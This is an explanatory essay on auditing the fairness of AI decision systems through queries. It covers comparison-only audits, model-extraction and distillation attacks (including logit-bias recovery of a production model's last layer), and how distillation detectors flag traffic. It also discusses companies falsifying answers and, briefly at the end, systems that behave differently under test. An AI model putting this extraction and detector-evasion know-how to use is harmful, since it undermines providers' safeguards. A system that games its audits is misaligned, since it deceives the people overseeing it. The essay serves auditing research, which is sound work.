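Companies may object that an auditor who can measure their model can also copy it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes an audit that reveals less. The auditor submits a pair of people, one from each group, and receives only the difference between the two decisions. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, so the difference is 1 if the system approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats both alike. A 0 doesn't tell the auditor whether the system approved both or refused both. With more than two groups, she submits one person from each and receives the difference for every pair.

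The average answer over random pairs is the demographic parity gap. If the system approves 60% of one group and 52% of the other, the average is 0.08 however the auditor pairs people, as long as each group's members are a random sample. By the normal approximation, about 4,800 random pairs would be enough to estimate the gap to within 0.02, the same accuracy as 4,800 separate queries in each group. Each comparison uses two inputs, so it counts as two queries.

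Ajarra and Basu's algorithm, ALeBi, is designed to use fewer comparisons by keeping a version space. Its candidates are *bias probes*, functions that predict the answer for any pair. ALeBi draws random pairs one by one and skips a pair if all the remaining candidates predict the same answer. Otherwise it queries the comparison and discards the candidates that predicted it wrongly. Finally, it calculates the gap from any surviving probe. The probe can also show where the gap is largest. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, the differences were larger for non-white defendants with several earlier arrests.

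The number of comparisons depends on two properties of the family of probes:

- The *star number*, s, is the largest number of pairs for which the family contains a baseline probe and, for every pair, another probe that differs from the baseline on that pair alone. The auditor may have to check each of these pairs separately.
- The *Daniely–Shwartz dimension*, DS, measures how varied the family's patterns of answers can be. It is similar to the VC dimension but allows more than two possible answers.

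If ε is the share of pairs on which the final probe may be wrong, then for a fixed level of confidence, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

comparisons needed in the worst case ≥ max{DS, min{s, 1/ε}}

comparisons ALeBi uses ≤ min{s, DS/ε}

The error in the gap can be as large as 2ε, because a wrong answer can be off by 2, for example when the probe predicts 1 and the truth is −1. The auditor therefore needs ε = 0.01 to guarantee an estimate within 0.02 of the true gap. For a family with DS = 20 and a very large s, the upper expression is 20/0.01 = 2,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. The main gain is that this number grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but only if the auditor knows a family that contains the true probe.

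Ajarra and Basu also prove that comparisons can be easier to learn than the rule behind them. For linear rules with two inputs, the ordinary star number is infinite. In their example it falls to 3 for comparisons, but only because they compare each person with just one other, whose inputs are the first person's rotated by 90 degrees. They point out that the advantage disappears if the auditor may compare any two people across the groups. A lender's applicants don't come in such pairs, so although the proof shows that an audit could need fewer queries, it doesn't show that a real audit would.

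#### How much the answers reveal

To measure what an audit gives away, Ajarra and Basu use *identity leakage*, the reduction in uncertainty about which model the company has:

leakage = log₂(candidates at the start / candidates still possible)

If the auditor starts with 1,000 candidate models and the answers rule out all but 20, the leakage is log₂(1,000/20) = 5.64 bits. Identifying the model would take log₂(1,000) = 9.97 bits, so she has a little over half the information she needs.

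They compared ALeBi with a full reconstruction, which queries individual decisions until it can identify a model and then calculates the gap from that model. They tested both on models they had trained on the COMPAS data, German credit records and data about school pupils. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi's error was generally smaller, but reconstruction had essentially no error when it identified the exact model from a finite list of candidates. ALeBi leaked much less information about the model. It also came closer to the true gap than Yan and Zhang's method on the COMPAS data, with an error of 0.00002 against 0.00005, but that difference is too small to matter to a regulator.

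#### When some answers are false

In another experiment, the company falsified some answers to hide the gap. A robust version of ALeBi handles this by asking for many similar comparisons and taking the most common answer. If the company falsifies each answer with probability p, and a similar pair has a different true answer with probability ρ, then an answer is misleading with probability of at most β = p + ρ − pρ. The number of repeats for each comparison is

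R = 2 / (1 − 2β)² × ln(2N / δ)

where N is the number of comparisons and δ the accepted chance of failure. With N = 100, and ρ and δ both 0.05, the auditor needs 33 repeats if the company falsifies 10% of its answers and 847 if it falsifies 40%.

On a linear model trained on the COMPAS data, the robust version's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the company could falsify 40% of answers. The error of full reconstruction rose from 0 to 0.074, and the company hid the unfairness in 20% of runs. The error of Yan and Zhang's method rose from 0.03 to 0.05 with at most 12% of answers falsified.

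This test seems inconsistent with the formula for R. At a rate of 40%, the formula gives at least 377 repeats even for a single comparison, but each set of similar pairs in the experiment contained only 256. The company also falsified about 41 answers per run, which at that rate implies only about 100 answers in total. The result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only if the company falsifies its answers less than half the time, whichever pair it is asked to compare. A company that always lied about one kind of applicant would give the same false answer to every similar comparison, so taking the most common answer would not correct the lie.

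### Who would supply the comparisons

Ordinary lending and hiring interfaces don't return the difference between a system's decisions about two people. An auditor who can query the system about each person can calculate the difference herself, but she then sees both decisions, so the company gains no confidentiality. To keep the decisions from her, someone else has to see them and give her only the difference.

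That person would also have to control the pairing. Suppose the auditor compares Alice, from group A, with Bea, from group B, and the answer is 1. The auditor now knows that the system refuses Bea. If she can then compare Bea with anyone from group A, each answer gives her the other person's decision, and she can start copying the model for half the population. ALeBi avoids this by drawing its pairs from a distribution that the auditor fixes in advance, but she has no reason to stick to it unless somebody makes her.

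The company is the obvious candidate because it already has the decisions. Ajarra and Basu suggest that the model's owner could even prepare the pool of people from which the auditor chooses. This would protect the model, but the company could leave out the applicants it treats worst, and the auditor would have no individual decisions with which to check the company's answers. She would need her own sample of applicants and a way to confirm that the answers came from the model the company actually uses.

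A regulator with the power to query the system directly could run the comparison service instead. Journalists or researchers could then submit pairs without seeing individual decisions. But the regulator would have little use for comparisons in its own audit, because it could count the approvals in each group itself.

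## Copying a language model's choices with a limited number of queries

Suppose an employer shows a language model two job applications at a time and asks which applicant to interview. Hartmann and colleagues could measure a single gap in GPT-4.1-mini's answers without copying the model, but an auditor who wants to predict the choice between any two applicants needs a surrogate that copies the model's choices. Because language models do many things, the auditor first has to decide which of them to copy.

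The auditor could try to copy the whole model, so that her surrogate responds to any request as the original would. She could copy a skill, such as answering factual questions, in which case the surrogate may word its answers differently or get more of them right. Or she could copy only the model's choices between applicants. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish copying a model's general behaviour from copying particular behaviours with prompts designed for the purpose. Companies that distil a rival's model on an industrial scale want its skills, but the auditor wants its choices, including the bad ones, so her surrogate doesn't need to generate text.

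### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

In early 2023 many developers thought they could nearly match ChatGPT by training a freely available model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's LLaMA models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that others had already made public, so they didn't have to query ChatGPT themselves for this part of the experiment. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

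The copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a copy did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. ChatGPT's own second answer used a list 83% of the time, so the copy had little room to improve. But on a test of factual questions, the larger LLaMA's score fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The copy did better when the team trained it for a narrower task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, and trained the same LLaMA model on those instead. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to model one narrow decision, but the scores measure accuracy, not agreement with ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 69% of the questions wrong, and the test doesn't show whether the copy gave the same wrong answers.

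### More queries, and sometimes a worse copy

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of copying a language model under the same conditions. The original was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and each copy started from the much smaller Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The copier saw only text, without any probabilities. The team tested four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries:

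- **SeqKD** sends prompts from a fixed pool, 80% of them ordinary chat requests, and trains the copy on the full answers.
- **SODA** starts from the SeqKD copy, has it answer the same prompts, and trains it to favour the original's answers over its own.
- **Model Leeching** puts prompts from the pool into a template, cuts each reply down to the bare answer, and trains on that.
- **QEDKS** starts from a few questions, generates more from templates and from the original's earlier replies, and trains on the full answers.

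Accuracy in the table is the average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Similarity compares the copy's answers with the original's on 3,000 other prompts, using a language model to match words by meaning. Identical answers score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | Similarity, 1,000 | Similarity, 10,000 |
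|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised accuracy by 0.6 points for SODA and lowered it for the other three. The copies began as capable models, and most of the prompts were everyday requests that could teach them little about science or mathematics. Gudibande and colleagues had similarly concluded that a modest amount of this kind of training adds almost no knowledge.

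The scores at 100 queries probably reflect the starting model more than the copying. SeqKD adjusts the copy's weights once for every 32 answers, so 100 answers allow only three or four adjustments. Liu and colleagues give no scores for Llama 3.1 before it was trained on any answers, so their table doesn't show how much the first 100 queries helped.

Model Leeching's similarity fell because it trains the copy on bare answers, so the copy learns to reply tersely while the original writes full responses. QEDKS used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data as Model Leeching but kept the full responses, and its similarity didn't change. Training without the working may also explain why Model Leeching was already seven points behind SeqKD on mathematics problems at 1,000 queries.

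SeqKD's similarity fell for a different reason: its copy began to repeat itself at 10,000 queries. In a typical answer, 46% of the four-word sequences were repeats, up from 12%. SODA's copy, which starts from SeqKD's, reached 41%. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the repetition, though QEDKS shows that training on many full answers doesn't necessarily cause it.

An auditor can learn little about choices from either measure. "Interview Alice before Bea" and "Interview Bea before Alice" use the same words and would probably get a high similarity score. The benchmark's closest test of choices used 508 multiple-choice questions, in a separate experiment with models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as the 72-billion-parameter original on 28% of questions. After 1,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA copies each matched the original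 on 25%, and the QEDKS copy on 47%. Alibaba's small chat model matched it on 71%, without training on the answers in the experiment. These questions have right answers, so two good models will often agree anyway. Still, an auditor should compare her surrogate with an off-the-shelf model before she concludes that her queries made it faithful.

#### Defences that could affect an auditor

Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences, some of which could hinder an honest auditor. Two programs that look for suspicious traffic flagged every batch of 50 QEDKS queries. One of them flagged no batches of SeqKD queries, and the other flagged one in twenty. Neither flagged ordinary traffic, but the team checked only four ordinary batches.

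Other defences alter the answers to make them less useful for training. One, ADS, cut the QEDKS copy's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% and its similarity from 0.14 to −0.07, while the SeqKD copy's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An auditor who varies one detail of an application at a time sends templated queries, as QEDKS does, so she is more likely to be flagged than someone who sends realistic requests at random.

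### Recovering one layer of a production model

All of these copies are approximate, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered part of a commercial model almost exactly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers, and its last layer turns these into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens that could come next. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h patterns. Once an outsider has collected the full scores for h prompts, each new list is a combination of the earlier ones. The outsider can find h by seeing when this starts, and can use the same scores to recover the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates that no outsider can undo.

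OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise any token's score. The team raised the scores of four tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five with a fixed reference token, then subtracted the increase, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's small model ada took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4. For gpt-3.5-turbo, finding h cost $200 to $800 depending on the version, and the team estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000.

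OpenAI had permitted the attack and confirmed the sizes the team found. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer. An auditor can't tell from the last layer alone whom a model would pick for an interview.

The probabilities themselves are much more useful to an auditor. If she asks the model to answer "A" or "B" and the API returns the probability of each, she can learn from one query how often it would choose A. One defence that Carlini and colleagues propose is to refuse only queries that both adjust the scores and ask for probabilities. She could still get the probabilities under this defence, because she doesn't need to adjust the scores.

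### What mathematicians can prove

Liu and Moitra (2024) prove in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that queries are enough to copy low-rank language models. These are simpler than large language models, and no one has a practical method for copying an entire large language model exactly. A language model can be described by a table with a row for every possible opening of a text, giving the probability of every possible continuation. The model has rank S if every row is a weighted sum of S fixed rows. Hidden Markov models, which were used in early language software, produce words as they move between hidden states. A hidden Markov model with S hidden states has rank at most S.

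In each query, the learner sends an opening and receives one random continuation. Liu and Moitra's algorithm builds a copy that gives any set of texts a probability within η of the true one. The number of queries it needs grows only as a fixed power of the vocabulary size, the text length, S and 1/η. Small errors would normally multiply with each new word, so the algorithm corrects the copy's internal state at every step.

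*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) brings the theory closer to real models by applying the idea of rank to the scores behind the probabilities. The learner has to see the scores for every possible next token. In a real model with a billion parameters, the error of a rank-d approximation shrank roughly as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as high. The paper's proof requires the error to shrink much faster than that.

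Neither result gives the number of queries an auditor needs. Both guarantees also hold only on average over text that the model would produce. If hiring questions made up less than η of that text, a copy could meet either guarantee and still be wrong about every applicant.

### Fitting a formula to the choices

An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by modelling the choices directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, A or B. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

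P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If one outcome has a utility of 1.0, another has 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), or a 73% chance that the model picks the first.

Covering all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes would take about 2.5 million queries, because the team asked most prompts ten times in each order. The method instead starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. It fits the formula, picks new pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, and repeats. A pair with very different utilities would probably just confirm what the formula already predicts. With the same number of queries, this method predicted choices better than picking pairs at random.

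Mazeika and colleagues don't state how many queries they used in total. As a rough guide, sorting 500 items takes at most about 4,000 comparisons if the answers never contradict each other. Repeating each comparison 20 times would take at most about 80,000 queries.

The fitted utilities were tested on held-back pairs by checking whether the model usually chose the outcome with the higher utility. Agreement rose steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples contained a contradiction, where the model chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

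Another of their experiments comes closer to an auditor's surrogate, although they ran it to change a model's values. They had Llama 3.3 play six American citizens voting on each of 12,746 pairs of outcomes, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10,196 of these questions, about 61,000 votes in all. On the remaining pairs, Llama 3.1 matched the majority vote 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before training. Ten thousand questions about one kind of choice therefore produced a fairly faithful copy. The test pairs were new but came from the same 373 outcomes, so the result doesn't show how well the copy would work on new outcomes.

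The utility formula has the same limitation. It assigns a number only to the items on the list, so it can't predict choices involving applicant 501. To predict new cases, the auditor has to relate the utilities to facts about the items. Mazeika and colleagues did this for quantities, using the curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b for N units of some good. This led to their best-known finding, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

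Such ratios can be sensitive to small errors. If two goods have the same a, one unit of the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second. With a = 0.5 and b₁ − b₂ = 1.15, the ratio is 10. If b₁ − b₂ is 0.95 instead, the ratio drops to 6.7.

### Wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with different versions of the same questions, because a common objection to this kind of study is that the answers depend on how the researcher asks. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and changed the labels A and B. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

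This is less reassuring for a hiring audit than it sounds. The outcomes ranged from an asteroid strike to a gift of $10, and those two will come out in the same order under almost any wording. Two well-qualified applicants differ much less, and a change in wording could reverse the choice between them without noticeably lowering the overall correlation.

The order of the options clearly affected GPT-4o's choices. When Mazeika and colleagues offered it $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as a sign of indifference, so they average the two orders and record a 50% chance for each option. Utilities fitted this way predicted held-out choices better.

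That may be the right way to study a model's preferences, but it could hide what an auditor is looking for. If the employer's software shows each pair of applicants once, in alphabetical order, the tool's decision policy includes its tendency to choose option "A", so applicants with names early in the alphabet win the close cases. The auditor should use the same order and wording as the employer.

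A surrogate built from A-or-B questions may poorly predict the choices of a tool that writes free-text recommendations. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

### Predicting one kind of answer from another

Several studies from 2026 test whether a small model can predict a language model's decisions in conditions it wasn't fitted on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses models' stated probabilities for various events to predict their decisions, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. It fits the predictor on two ways of framing the questions and tests it on a third, and does the same with subject areas. The predictor worked much less well on less capable models, whose stated probabilities were a poorer guide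 to their choices.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) describes a surrogate that failed outside the conditions it was built for. At each of 100 steps, 17 copies of a language model each chose whether to move forward, move back or stay put, which took 1,700 calls per run. The surrogate's only inputs were numbers summarising where the other copies were. It correctly predicted that a copy would stay put when the others were spread symmetrically, but it predicted the same in group runs where the language model moved. The researchers corrected the surrogate, froze it and tested it on 44 new runs. If those were the same size, the test alone took about 75,000 calls.

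For a narrow enough question, the surrogate can be an ordinary statistical model. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fits one to a language model's predictions of heart disease from facts such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and uses it to find biases and errors in what the language model has learned.

### The cost of randomness

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If an auditor sees only the answers, she has to estimate the probability of a choice by repeating the question. To get within e of the true probability p with 95% confidence, she needs about

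n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

repeats. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 385. At p = 0.9 it falls to 139. Finding out whether a change of name alters an applicant's chances takes more, because both estimates contain errors. To get the difference within 5 points, she needs about 770 repeats for each name.

The auditor needs far fewer repeats if she only wants to know which answer is more common. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time, the majority of five repeats will match that answer 99% of the time. If it gives that answer 55% of the time, she needs about 270 repeats to be 95% sure that the majority will match it.

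Repeating queries about the same applicant is wasteful if the auditor wants an average over many applicants. Asking once about each of 385 different applicants estimates the share the model would interview with the same 5-point margin as asking 385 times about one person estimates that person's chance. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer would remove most of the randomness, but if the employer doesn't use that setting, the auditor would be testing a different system.

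### What 10,000 queries can buy

With 10,000 queries, the auditor could estimate how often the model chooses one applicant over another, to within 5 percentage points, for 25 pairs of applicants. She could instead submit 10,000 different applicants once each and estimate the overall interview rate to within 1 percentage point.

She can also build a simple surrogate. Suppose the tool judges one application at a time, and she writes a template with 20 details that each have two versions, such as two colleges, two names, or a gap in employment and no gap. For each application, she tosses a coin to choose the version of each detail. In 10,000 applications, each version will appear about 5,000 times, so comparing the interview rates for a detail's two versions gives its effect to within 2 percentage points. The same queries give the effects of all 20 details, and she can add these effects in a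 formula that predicts the tool's interview rate for any combination.

The formula will be wrong where the effect of one detail depends on another, for example if an employment gap counts against women more than men. She can use the same answers to estimate the interaction between each of the 190 possible pairs of details to within about 4 points. Around ten pairs will seem to interact by chance alone, so she should save some queries to retest the pairs that seem to interact. Her results also hold only for this template and this job.

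Providers charge by the token, so the cost depends on the length of the application and the reply. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received, 10,000 queries cost about $50 if each application with its instructions is 1,000 tokens long and the model replies with one word. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each decision, and the provider charges for them, the cost rises to $300. Very short queries cost far less. Carlini and colleagues paid $200 for nearly 40 million of them, or about 5 cents per 10,000.

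Time can be a tighter limit than money. At the rate Wang and colleagues queried chat products, 10,000 queries would take 200 hours, or more than eight days without a break.

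## The distillation campaigns against Claude and the defences they prompted

Some AI companies have sent language models far more queries than any auditor could afford. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly training their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange appears to be one request and its reply, or one query.

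Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that, in a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the largest campaign Anthropic had measured. It also gave figures for four other developers.

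| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Anthropic reported it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | September |
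| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | September |

The two Alibaba periods overlap by five weeks, and Anthropic does not state whether the larger figure includes the smaller, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. The larger figure averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At that rate, an auditor's 10,000 queries would take nine minutes.

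### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic said it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other companies, but it didn't publish this evidence. The counts are probably sound, since Anthropic can see its own traffic, but outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter and used the February post to argue for American limits on chip exports to China.

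On 8 September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. For some companies, they list the American models involved. At least one detail looks wrong, because the agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025.

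None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June letter. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied to a White House official who said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 quotes him in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joking that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record.

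Xia has a point if the claim is that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. But a developer can add new data late in training and switch to a new source quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence about K3.

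Chinese officials reject the accusations. In July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said they were made without "any actual evidence" and reflected a double standard, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the agencies' advisory, the foreign ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

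### What the volumes show about copying

Even if the figures are all accurate, an auditor can't use them to estimate how many queries a faithful copy requires. The developers wanted Claude's skills, mainly coding, reasoning and using software tools, and had no reason to reproduce its mistakes.

The developers also used many of the exchanges for purposes other than giving a copy examples to imitate. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of one batch of 3 million to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers, and Alibaba used it to help build training software. But the counts leave out some of the data. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and Anthropic doesn't say how much it bought.

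Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could greatly improve a model's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the campaign figures are not a minimum. Anthropic did not publish how many fewer.

No one has published how often the resulting models make the same decisions as Claude. The available evidence concerns skill or style. Kimi K3 rivals Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks, according to DW, but benchmarks measure accuracy rather than how often a model agrees with Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users caught an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, sometimes calling itself Claude. That suggests Claude's text was in its training data, but doesn't show whether it would pick the same job applicant as Claude.

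Moonshot's models also probably match Claude only partly. The three agencies say that Moonshot collected answers from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Where those models disagree, no single model can match them all. Moonshot also has its own methods. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks, but that advances in network design and efficiency have to come from the developer's own research. The university is defending Chinese developers, but the technical point is reasonable.

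A tester could measure the fidelity with few queries. Asking Kimi and Claude the same 385 hiring questions would be enough to estimate their rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points. The tester would also need to ask a third model with no known link to Claude, for comparison.

The campaigns created an unexpected problem for auditors of the Chinese models. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from some users of coding tools. If so, an auditor who queried Kimi at that time may have built a surrogate that partly models Claude.

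### Defences, and how an audit can set them off

Anthropic has built classifiers that look for distillation in its traffic. The signs are a very large number of requests on a few subjects, repetitive wording, and content that would be valuable for training. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like distillation. When Anthropic is confident it has found a campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. The three agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage that is high relative to the price of the subscription.

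An auditor might send 10,000 versions of one job application, with 20 details each set by coin toss. Her account would be new, she would use as much of her allowance as she could, and every request would have the same structure and subject. The accounts in the February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each, so hers would send about 15 times as many.

Other features count in her favour. She uses one account in her own name, and 10,000 one-word hiring decisions would do little to improve a rival's model. But she may well want Claude to explain each decision, and asking for explanations would make her requests look more like an attempt to collect Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic also has a detector for.

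Comparing several companies' models could put an auditor's access at greater risk. The agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers match up suspicious activity across their services, and Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about distillation. An auditor who sends the same 10,000 applications to Claude, GPT and Gemini produces the kind of match they would look for. If one company flags her by mistake, that could affect her access to the others' models.

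Account checks may also affect researchers more than ordinary customers. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers had exploited these routes most often. Users who show signs of abuse may have to prove their identity or lose access. An honest auditor can usually pass these checks, unless she works somewhere Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China or Russia.

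Anthropic has not described any case of mistakenly blocking a researcher, and it has not published how often its classifiers flag legitimate customers. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring because, while a banned auditor might complain publicly, one who received altered answers might never find out.

### Hidden reasoning

Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the output less useful for training another model. This has little effect on an auditor who is modelling only the decisions, but it leaves less evidence for one who wants to check the reasons behind them.

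A related defence matters more for some audits. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't edit the instructions or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation with several turns. If a hiring tool discusses an applicant over five messages, an auditor testing whether his name affects the final decision can no longer change the name in the first message and keep Claude's later reasoning. She has to rerun the whole conversation under the new name.

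This is the right test for the name's total effect anyway, because the name could influence every reply. But the replies also vary by chance between runs, so she needs more repeats to separate the name's effect from that variation. If the tool makes its decision from a single message, the restriction changes nothing.

### When the answers have been altered

The most troubling advice for auditors is the agencies' second recommendation, that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that their campaigns gain less. In February, Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Its September list of defences includes the summarised reasoning but no secret changes to answers.

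If a company did follow the advice and flagged an auditor by mistake, she would be modelling the altered answers. Suppose a hiring tool would invite 60% of men and 52% of women to interview, a gap of 8 points. The company replaces a random quarter of her answers with the result of a coin toss. She then measures

men: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 57.5%

women: 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 50% = 51.5%

and reports a gap of 6 points. In general, replacing a share q of the answers in this way multiplies the gap by 1 − q. More queries don't help, because they only measure the wrong gap more precisely.

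Testing the surrogate may not reveal the problem either, since the test queries go through the same flagged account. If the company replaced answers with coin tosses, the auditor would at least see lower fidelity. Even a perfect copy of the tool would mispredict half of the replaced answers, or 12.5% of the total, though she might attribute this to the model's ordinary randomness. If the company instead altered answers by a consistent rule, such as rejecting anyone with an employment gap, her surrogate could learn the rule and match every test answer, and she would certify it even though it copied a system that no employer uses.

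A real defence might change only longer explanations, because one-word decisions have little training value, but an auditor can't count on this. One defence that Liu and colleagues tested mainly harmed the copy built from templated queries like hers.

### Whether the terms allow a surrogate

CNN reported in February that most leading providers of proprietary models, including Anthropic, explicitly ban distillation. Whether such a ban applies to an auditor depends on its wording. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both bar customers from using outputs to build competing models. A ban of that kind would probably allow a surrogate that only predicts whom a hiring tool will interview, because the surrogate does not compete with Claude. A ban on training any model on the outputs would forbid the surrogate and, read literally, might even forbid a simple formula fitted to 10,000 decisions.

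An auditor who only counts approvals in two groups doesn't train a model, so a ban on training would not apply to her. She could still set off the classifiers, because they respond to the pattern of her queries, not to what she does with the answers. Hartmann and colleagues' method for bounding a gap is a less clear case, because it trains two small language models on the system's scores.

A specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Some large technology companies worry about overly broad rules. In a letter published in July by Nvidia's chief executive, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others described distillation as essential for evaluating and improving models, and asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods with unauthorised data collection.

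For now, an auditor's safest course is to get the provider's written permission, as Carlini and colleagues did before they extracted part of OpenAI's models. The permission should cover training a surrogate and exempt her account from blocking and altered answers. But to get it, she has to tell the provider which account is hers and roughly what she plans to test.

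## Systems that answer auditors differently or change after the audit

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to turn on their full emissions controls only during testing. The software recognised the standard test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US standards allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, helped uncover the scheme by studying emissions in real driving.

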